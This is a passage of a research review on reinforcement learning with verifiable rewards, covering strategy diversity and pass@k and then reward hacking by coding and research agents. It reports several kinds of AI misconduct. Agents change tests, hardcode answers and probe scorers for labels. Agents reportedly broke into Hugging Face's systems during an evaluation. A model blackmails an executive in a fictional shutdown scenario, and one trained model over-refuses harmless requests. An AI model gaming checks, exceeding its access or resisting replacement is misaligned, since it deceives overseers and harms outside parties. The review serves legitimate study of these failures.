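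An agent should become more certain as it learns, so Tai and colleagues intervene only when entropy keeps falling while reward has levelled off. They restore the last version saved before the collapse and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The retrained agent did better on a validation test, but it was allowed 75 tool calls on the final check, so the larger number of calls may explain part of the improvement.

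### Losing errors and losing strategies

A fall in entropy can mean that a model makes fewer mistakes, or that it words the same solution more uniformly. It can also mean that the model has lost a correct way of solving the problem. To tell these apart, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, using six versions of RLVR. They then grouped each model's valid correct solutions by the strategy used and calculated an effective number of strategies:

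N = e^H

H is the entropy of the strategies' shares, not of the tokens. Four equally common strategies give N = 4. If one strategy's share grows to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, N drops to about 2.56, so the model has kept 64% of its original variety. N covers only correct solutions, so removing errors does not affect it.

The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with greedy decoding, pass@64 on the same benchmark, and strategies retained, all in per cent. It omits Clip-Cov, whose 7-billion-parameter run is the one that ended in near-total failure.

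| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 / 92.8 / 100 | 36.0 / 94.8 / 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 / 93.0 / 94.2 | 71.8 / 93.0 / 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 / 91.2 / 91.1 | 77.2 / 92.6 / 88.8 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 / 93.6 / 94.8 | 68.6 / 94.0 / 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 / 93.2 / 99.9 | 73.2 / 94.8 / 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 / 85.6 / 83.7 | 71.0 / 89.6 / 85.9 |

Every trained model lost some variety, but much less than the term "entropy collapse" implies. Token entropy fell close to zero early in GTPO training, yet the models kept about 85% of their effective number of strategies. This is possible because token entropy is averaged over the whole answer. If a model chooses between two strategies with equal probability at one token and the other 999 tokens are fully determined, its average entropy is 0.0007, but it still uses both strategies equally often.

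Part of the fall in entropy also comes from making fewer errors. When Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same problems, the wrong ones had higher token entropy in all 12 trained models, although for two of them the difference could have been due to chance.

Retaining strategies seems to matter more for repeated attempts than for a single one. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO had the highest accuracy in the table but kept fewer strategies than the one trained with GRPO. Pass@64 tended to be higher in models that retained more strategies, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across the six 3-billion-parameter models and 1.00 across five larger ones. Yu and colleagues call this link exploratory. They trained each model only once, and a language model judged whether solutions were valid.

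### How the score decides what is optimal

Whether an agent should keep a second strategy depends on how its designer scores it. Suppose strategy A solves 60% of problems and strategy B solves the other 40%, but the agent can't tell which kind of problem it faces. If the score counts only one attempt per problem, the agent should always use A, because choosing B on any problem lowers its expected score.

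Now suppose the agent makes two independent attempts and the score counts the better one. If it always uses A, the second attempt adds nothing and the score stays at 0.60. If it instead chooses A with probability p each time, it fails on an A-type problem only when both attempts use B, and on a B-type problem only when both use A. Its expected score is

1 − 0.6(1 − p)² − 0.4p²

This is highest at p = 0.6, where it equals 1 − 0.096 − 0.144 = 0.76. The same mixture succeeds on a single attempt only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so it improves success over two attempts but lowers single-attempt success by 8 percentage points from the 60% reached at p = 1.

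Ordinary RLVR scores each attempt separately, so it pushes the agent towards always using A. That is the best policy for that score, so this differs from the lock-in that sent the gridworld models into the water. Using both strategies is worthwhile only if the agent gets several attempts and something, such as a set of tests, can identify the successful one. An agent that remembers its first attempt can do even better by trying A and then B, which training across successive attempts encourages.

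### Training on pass@k

If users will run a model several times and keep the best result, designers can train it directly on pass@k by rewarding a group of k answers when at least one is right. An unusual attempt that fails then does not reduce the reward if another answer in the group succeeds.

This also changes which problems matter most. Raising a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 3% adds almost 7 percentage points to pass@8, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.06 points. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured training effort by the total size of the advantages. That total peaks on problems the model solves half the time in ordinary training, but a quarter of the time in pass@8 training.

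The emphasis on hard problems can reduce accuracy on single attempts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier work on code generation in which pass@k rose while pass@1 fell, and attributes this to conflicts between the updates that would improve each measure. The model uses the same weights for all problems, so a change that helps with a hard problem may worsen answers to easier ones. This loss adds to the one from mixing strategies in the example above. Training on pass@k is therefore risky for a model whose users will see only one answer.

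### Does training add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a dispute about what RLVR teaches. It compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems, in some tests drawing over a thousand answers per problem. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

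Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@128. For example, if a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@128 is nearly 100%. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, both figures become 50%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new kinds of reasoning. They contrasted RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers and can pick up reasoning it did not have before.

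A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same reversal in programming, where guessing an answer that passes every test is nearly impossible.

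Ba and colleagues largely confirmed the narrowing but found an exception. They compared GRPO with evolution strategies (ES), which make random changes to a model's weights, score each altered model and move the weights toward the versions that scored well. Both methods used the same kind of reward and roughly the same amount of computation. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@32. The first three models were trained on GSM8K and the last on harder mathematics.

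| Model | Base | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

After training on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the base model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons, though the average losses on pass@32 were at most 1.6 points. After training on the harder problems, GRPO's average pass@32 rose slightly. ES had a higher average pass@32 than GRPO for all four models, so the narrowing depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. But ES gained less than GRPO on single attempts, and for Qwen2.5-7B it lost half a point.

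Much of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. If a base model solves a problem on 0.3% of attempts, its pass@1024 is about 95%, so the problem is within its reach by Yue and colleagues' measure. Someone who asks only once, though, will almost certainly not get a correct answer. Training that raised the rate to 50% would only sharpen an existing ability by that measure, but it would make the model far more useful.

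*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that sharpening can produce new abilities. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on simpler problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem in 12% of attempts. No realistic number of samples would have revealed this ability in the base model, even though training improved only steps the model could already do.

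Other evidence suggests that much of the gain comes from using existing skills at the right time. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still open, but cites findings that base models can already check their work and backtrack, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. It also cites an experiment in which starting the answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovered much of the gain without training.

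*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RLVR can't effectively train a model beyond the base model's limits, because the problems that most require new reasoning provide no reward to learn from. It argues that a curriculum, which orders the training problems by difficulty, can overcome this. If practice on easier problems raises a model's success rate on a hard one from near zero to 2%, about 15% of its groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer, and GRPO can start to learn from them.

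## Coding agents that turn from solving the task to passing the test

In programming tasks, the verifiable reward usually comes from tests, which are only a proxy for working code. Suppose a developer asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers, and the only test checks that 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6. A function that returns 6 for every list would pass this test.

An agent whose code keeps failing can therefore keep improving the code or look for another way to pass the tests. Unlike an agent that repeats a failed call, one that looks for another way to pass does change strategy, but the new strategy no longer pursues what the developer wanted. Some agents look for a shortcut even before they have failed. Others try to solve the task and still produce code that passes the tests but breaks in use, because the tests are incomplete.

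### What a passing test leaves out

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how developers build tests for training coding agents. They take a change that programmers made to a real project, restore the code to its earlier state, and keep the tests that came with the change. These tests must fail on the old code and pass on the new code. This confirms that the tests detect the original fix, but they may still reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones.

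Some tests accept wrong code, and others reject correct code. During training, these errors reward wrong code and penalise correct code. The Qwen Team found tests that checked something unrelated to the described task, and tests that passed only if the program reproduced a typing error.

Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were faulty much more often than tasks it usually solved. Repeated failure can therefore mean that the test or the instructions are wrong, in which case an agent may be unable to pass honestly.

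### Parts that work separately and fail together

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can overstate the quality of a program. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to the core of an operating system (110,000 lines). The agents saw a written specification and a set of tests that checked one feature at a time. A second set of tests, which the agents never saw, combined the same features as a real user would. The difference is

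gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Zhao and colleagues describe one agent's attempt at a task that required building a database. Selecting records, joining two tables and grouping results each worked, so the program passed every visible test, but it passed only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had built each feature separately, so the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table.

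Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. But when they read a selection of the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Failures like the database's, which they do not consider deliberate, accounted for much more of the gap. An honest programmer who tested one feature at a time could make the same mistake, so the gap shows how misleading the visible tests were but not what the agent was trying to do.

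Claude Opus 4.6 built a compiler under continuous human supervision, using more than 900 established test programs. A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run. When Zhao and colleagues tried this one on SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but failed to reject invalid ones. Its developers had never tested it on an invalid program, because all of their test programs were valid.

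### When the search software chooses the fake

The clearest deliberate exploit in SpecBench also involved a compiler. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers without translating any code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search harness kept several versions and chose between them by visible score, so it replaced the real compiler with the fake one. The agent wrote the exploit, but the harness made the final switch, and it would have done so regardless of why the agent wrote it.

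Giving the agents more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the average gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that had the ability but lacked the signal, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right.

More attempts did not reliably close the gap either. In an earlier study included with SpecBench, the same group had agents speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. A piece of code could run faster by itself without speeding up the larger program that used it. The share of tasks with an apparent gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

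The researchers also asked the agents to review their work for signs of reward hacking each time the score improved. This reduced the share of tasks with an apparent gain but no real one from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of tasks, in algorithm design, the same review raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

To separate cheating from honest mistakes, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created tasks that a correct program must fail. They started from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which consists of short algorithm problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of faults in real software projects. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

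- In the **one-off** version, one expected answer is wrong. For example, a function that identifies prime numbers has to report that 7 is not prime.
- In the **conflicting** version, the wrong test stands beside the original, so the function has to report both that 7 is prime and that it is not.

For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded altered tests that either the original fix or the unchanged code could pass. This left 349 tasks in each version, along with 103 from LiveCodeBench. The researchers instructed the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests contradicted the specification. The cheating rate is the share of tasks on which a model passed the altered tests despite these instructions.

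GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%, while GPT-4.1 rarely cheated. Cheating was less common on the short problems, where GPT-5's rate was 2.9% in the one-off version. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models all date from 2025, so their rates are weak evidence of how the newest models behave.

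The conflicting version gives the cleaner measure because its tests require the same function to return two different answers for the same input, which no sensible reading of a task would require. When a single test disagrees with the specification, a model might take the test as a correction and follow it in good faith.

Some models cheated by changing the tests, and others by writing code that recognised the tests or interfered with how they compared answers. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

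Cheating can be hard to identify even with a complete record of the work. When Zhong and colleagues had other language models review the records, the reviewers caught 86–89% of cheats on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case that a reviewer missed, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the task and said the code was needed for compatibility with older programs. The researchers could not determine whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

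### Instructions and permission to stop

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on the short problems. In the conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under instructions to implement the specification and leave the tests alone that did not mention that the tests might be wrong. Under the strict instructions to stop if it found a contradiction, it cheated 1% of the time. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The wording did not significantly change how many of the original problems the models solved.

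Some of the cheating under the looser instructions may reflect uncertainty about priorities. One version asked the model to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so the model had to choose. This explanation does not apply to the strict instructions, under which GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time on the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 66% under the looser ones.

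If failure drives models to cheat, they should cheat more when they can try again after a failed submission. Allowing several submissions did raise the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, but only from 33% to 38%. It also raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Models that cheated when allowed only one submission may still have failed first, because they had tools for running code and full access to the tests, so they could discover that their program failed before they submitted it.

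Letting the models end a run by asking for human help made a much larger difference. The strict instructions were to stop if a test was wrong, but the harness made the models continue for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original tasks fell relatively little, presumably because the models sometimes gave up on problems they could have solved.

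For the two OpenAI models, most of the cheating depended on the harness offering no acceptable way to stop, since the weights and the tests were the same with and without the exit. Earlier training may still explain why the models cheated when they had to continue, and why Claude Opus 4.1 used the exit so little.

Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them reduced the cheating rate to almost zero but lowered honest performance. Letting the models read but not change the tests preserved honest performance and stopped the most common kind of cheating among Claude models, but not the other kinds.

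Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original was easier, which complicates the link between failure and cheating. Zhong and colleagues suggest that cheating in a large project, like solving the task, takes time and an understanding of the code, so a model that lacks that understanding may be unable to do either.

### The "desperate" pattern inside a model

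Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes what happened inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it failed at a task of this kind. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the activity of its artificial neurons. This gave them a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they could look for while the model did other things.

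To check that the patterns reflected more than emotional words, the researchers gave the model messages that differed only in a number. In one set, a user reported taking a dose of a painkiller and asked for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

In the coding example, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The "desperate" pattern was weak during this attempt, grew stronger after each failure, and peaked when the model considered cheating. The model had noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, which allowed a shortcut that would give wrong answers for other lists. When the shortcut passed the tests, the pattern subsided.

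To test whether a pattern that rises before cheating helps cause it, Anthropic used steering, artificially strengthening or weakening a pattern while the model works. On a set of similar impossible tasks, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less often. Steering had a similar effect outside coding. In a fictional scenario where an early version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced, it blackmailed an executive 22% of the time. The "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and the "calm" pattern lowered it.

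These experiments show that the "desperate" pattern can influence cheating, but not how much of the effect of repeated failure is due to the pattern. Repeated failures also give the model evidence that no honest solution exists, which could lead it to cheat even if the pattern didn't change. A more direct test would hold the pattern at its starting level as failures accumulate and check whether cheating still becomes more likely.

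The results also do not show that the model feels desperate. Anthropic states that they leave open whether language models feel anything at all. The pattern gets its name from stories about desperate characters, and Anthropic's explanation is that a model trained to predict human writing has to learn how people in such situations behave. The patterns are mostly short-lived and do not work like a lasting mood. When the model writes a story, for example, they follow the emotions of its characters.

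The model's written reasoning did not reliably reveal the pattern behind it. When the researchers weakened the "calm" pattern, the model cheated more and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, cheating increased just as much, but the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. Monitoring the text for signs of panic would miss these cases. Anthropic proposes monitoring the patterns as an early warning, and suggests that teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation might reduce cheating.

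### Looking for an existing answer

Agents can usually solve ordinary programming tasks honestly, but they can also take a shortcut if the original programmers' fix is available somewhere. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether agents look for that fix when it isn't available. Gui blocked the agents' internet access and removed later versions of the code from the projects' records. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects. Eight models from five Chinese developers, and Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison, attempted each task three times.

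The agents could read the code but not change it, so they had to work out a fix without trying it. A failure in this study therefore means the agent's reasoning stalled, not that a test returned an error.

Nearly every model searched for the answer at least once. The search usually began after honest work had stalled, and widened from the project's own records to the rest of the computer. Of the ten tasks that did not come from the Linux project, Gui counted attempts to cheat by MiniMax M3.1 Flash on nine and by Kimi K2.7 on only one. Kimi's attempt was on a task about a fault in how the software was set up, where Gui considers it reasonable to inspect the installed software. Claude Opus 4.8's only suspicious action in the whole study was on the same task. Gui did not test any GPT models.

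Gui reports that harder tasks drew attempts to cheat from more models, which seems to contradict the finding from ImpossibleBench, but the two studies count different things. Zhong and colleagues count successful cheats, which take skill, whereas Gui counts attempts, none of which could succeed. Gui also measures difficulty by how much results vary between runs, so tasks that a model sometimes solves score highest, while tasks that it always or never solves score equally low. The result is therefore better evidence that agents search when success is uncertain than that they search more as tasks get harder.

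Not every search followed a stalled attempt. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the developers had already published a fix and tried to download it. It worked out its own fix only after this and several other searches had failed. Looking for an existing fix first would be sensible in ordinary work, but it counts as cheating here because the exercise tests whether the agent can find the fix by reasoning.

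### What training rewards

Gui argues that searching for the answer is a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer was available. The study cannot test this, because it did not train any models. But the Qwen Team recorded how often such behaviour occurred in attempts by one of its own models at training tasks, and how often those attempts passed the tests. An automated reviewer identified the behaviours, and one attempt could include several:

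| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Most of these behaviours went with a lower success rate. Agents may have turned to them when honest work was going badly, but the rate may also be lower because the Qwen Team had removed some of the leaks that would have let them succeed. Attempts that retrieved a ready-made solution, however, passed more often than average. If the reward depends only on passing, training on these attempts would tend to make retrieval more common, and a later model might then try it first rather than only after honest work had failed.

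The Qwen Team's results support the idea that training matters. The team filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests and monitored how agents reached their solutions. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by a shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. *The Verification Horizon* gives these figures for both measures together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

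Which remedy is likely to work depends on whether the agent tries to solve the task before looking for the answer. Permission to stop can help an agent that has run out of honest options, as it did with GPT-5. It does little for an agent that looks for the answer first, because that agent hasn't yet found a reason to stop. Developers then have to block access to the answer or stop rewarding its use. None of these measures would have fixed the database in SpecBench, which needed tests that combined its features.

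### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were looking for solutions to their evaluation tasks after getting stuck. They first asked one another for help on an unauthorised message board, and struggling agents then began to search outside services. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. But much of the intrusion took place after the agents had found a way to cheat. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning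 and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents developed a cheat that worked across the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI says that most agents already had the correct answer but believed, from published descriptions of ExploitGym, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so continuing the attack did not improve their scores.

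## Nine research agents working towards one score

In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on one research problem and scored them all in the same way. The experiment gave the agents a shared forum, whereas those that broke into Hugging Face had exchanged ideas on an unauthorised message board. An agent whose approach failed could think of another or take one from the forum, so its next strategy depended on the team's results as well as its own.

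### The problem and the score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak language model (the teacher) labels training examples for a stronger one (the student). The teacher makes mistakes, and researchers look for ways to train the student without passing them on.

In this experiment, the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The student had to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

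PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher's labels and reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.25. If the student does worse than its teacher, the PGR is negative.

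PGR is a proxy too. The researchers wanted methods that would work for other models and tasks, but the score covered one pair of models on one kind of data.

### Nine agents and five days

Each agent ran experiments in its own sandbox. It could post findings to the forum, exchange code with the other agents, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes but did not limit the number of submissions. Each agent also received a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent was told to use tools for examining a model's internal activity, and another was told to think about giving some training examples more weight.

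Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents, which worked far more hours than the two people and could invent new methods while the people tuned existing ones. The agents could also score as many variants as they liked on the test data, so part of their best score may be luck. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the best method later did well on other data.

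### The same prompt and the same ideas

Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without separate starting directions. To compare the teams, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the entropy of the families in use across each team. The entropy is 3.2 bits if nine agents work on nine different families, and 0.8 bits if seven work on one family and two on another.

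The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, while the directed team kept using a variety of methods. The undirected team improved more slowly and finished with a lower PGR, though still almost three times the human result.

Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse, a term researchers also use for the loss of variety during training, but here no agent's weights changed. Nine copies of one model with the same prompt are likely to start with similar ideas even if they never communicate. The forum may have made their ideas more similar, but both teams had it, so this comparison can't show its effect. The comparison also includes only one team of each kind. The researchers estimated the uncertainty in the entropy by resampling the agents within a team, which treats them as independent even though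 they read one another's findings.

Detailed instructions made the agents less effective. During development, the researchers tried a fixed workflow in which agents proposed ideas, wrote a plan, wrote the code, ran a quick test, trained the model and analysed the results. Without this workflow, agents often ran a small experiment to check an idea's main assumption before starting full training.

In another trial, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded sensible didn't work. The agents wasted computing time on them when they could have switched to other work after early bad results. Wen and colleagues saw these patterns in many development runs but did not test them at full scale.

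### Dropping and combining ideas

An agent can't tell from a poor PGR alone why an idea failed. A sound method can score below zero because one training setting is wrong. Wen and colleagues argue that evolutionary search, which selects and modifies ideas by score alone, might abandon the whole direction after such a result, whereas an agent that reads the training log can find the faulty setting, correct it and run the experiment again. They do not count how often agents rescued an idea this way.

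The agents also combined ideas. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a pattern inside the student that separates better replies from worse ones, without using labels. It gives more weight to training examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher. It then makes small random changes to the student's weights and favours changes that keep the student's preference the same when the two replies swap places. Finally, it combines the predictions of 16 students.

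At first, the agents' methods became more complex as their scores rose. Later, scores kept rising while complexity stayed about the same. The agents usually tested which parts of a method helped, so they had already removed most of the parts that didn't.

### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues used the chat data for the main search because agents found too many shortcuts in the other two datasets, maths and programming. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge to see whether it worked. Both shortcuts produce accurate labels without any progress on learning from a weak teacher.

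Agents also used the scoring server to discover labels. For each of the five examples they were least sure about, they changed only that prediction and checked whether the PGR rose. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring version and used it to train the next generation. With these submissions, the agents were exploring the test data instead of the research problem.

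Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and still found the same tricks. None of the researchers had predicted these behaviours. Anthropic states that it detected and disqualified the entries. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact, also reports that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheat brazenly, and that it is difficult to predict when.

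### Other datasets and a production model

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on the maths and programming data, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in programming, where it did about twice as well as the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 in maths but made the student worse than its teacher in programming. The second method relied on the student's own guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

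Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, but the improvement of 0.5 points was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, well below the best result of 0.97. So one good method failed to carry over, but the trial doesn't show that the best one would also have failed. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they got from the model was too weak because they had asked it only for a forced choice between reply A and reply B.

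### A broader score and withheld benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used a score that was harder to raise with a narrow trick. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had to correct one of ten faults in small open models. One fault was sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

Each team worked towards a combined score on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how far a method moved the model from its untrained score towards a perfect score, as a percentage of that gap. The combined score was the geometric mean of these percentages. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of three gaps scores 43%, while one that closes 90%, 90% and 0% scores zero. The researchers withheld a further benchmark from the agents to test whether the improvements were real. A monitor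 checked the code before each run, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general abilities.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The choice of score seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on another.

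Even a broad score could reward an unwanted strategy. In a week-long run, twelve agents tried to correct ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on a combined scale, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed their checks reached 21.6. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

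Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 agents work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agents closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, but it doesn't come from a held-out test, because the agents were raising the same audit score that the researchers report.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported as their best came from cheating.

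### Do different starting points help?

The August study gives less support to varied starting points. For one fault, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams without human ideas, seven in which all five agents started from the same human idea, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. The teams with different ideas began with more variety (1.9 bits) than those with a shared idea (1.5 bits). This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team ended near 0.4 bits. Their scores did not clearly differ, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

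The August result may differ from the April result because the August teams started from detailed proposals instead of vague directions, or because they had all read a survey of the same literature. The April difference could also have been partly due to chance. The August experiment is stronger evidence about its own task because it repeated each condition seven times.

The August teams converged on one published technique for sycophancy, using it in 98% of methods, but teams working on two other faults switched to a different kind of training after that training began to score better. The teams may still have missed good options. When Chen and colleagues rejected proposals that a judge considered unoriginal, the winning method for power seeking was much safer in a separate audit. But originality alone does not reliably produce safer methods, since the winning method for sycophancy did worse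 in the same audit.

### Copying a shortcut from another agent

An agent that reads the forum may pick up a shortcut as easily as a good idea. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained open models on documents about the software that runs programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing those tests. The models learned to interfere with the tests instead of solving the tasks.

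The researchers used two of these models as "sources". They showed a source's passing programs to other models as examples, then gave those models different tasks. They counted a shortcut only if the new program contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check. The table gives the percentage of programs with a confirmed shortcut after ten examples. Its last column covers only attempts that failed at first, and shows how often the model used a shortcut after receiving the error report.

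| Model | Qwen source | Gemma source | Qwen source, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
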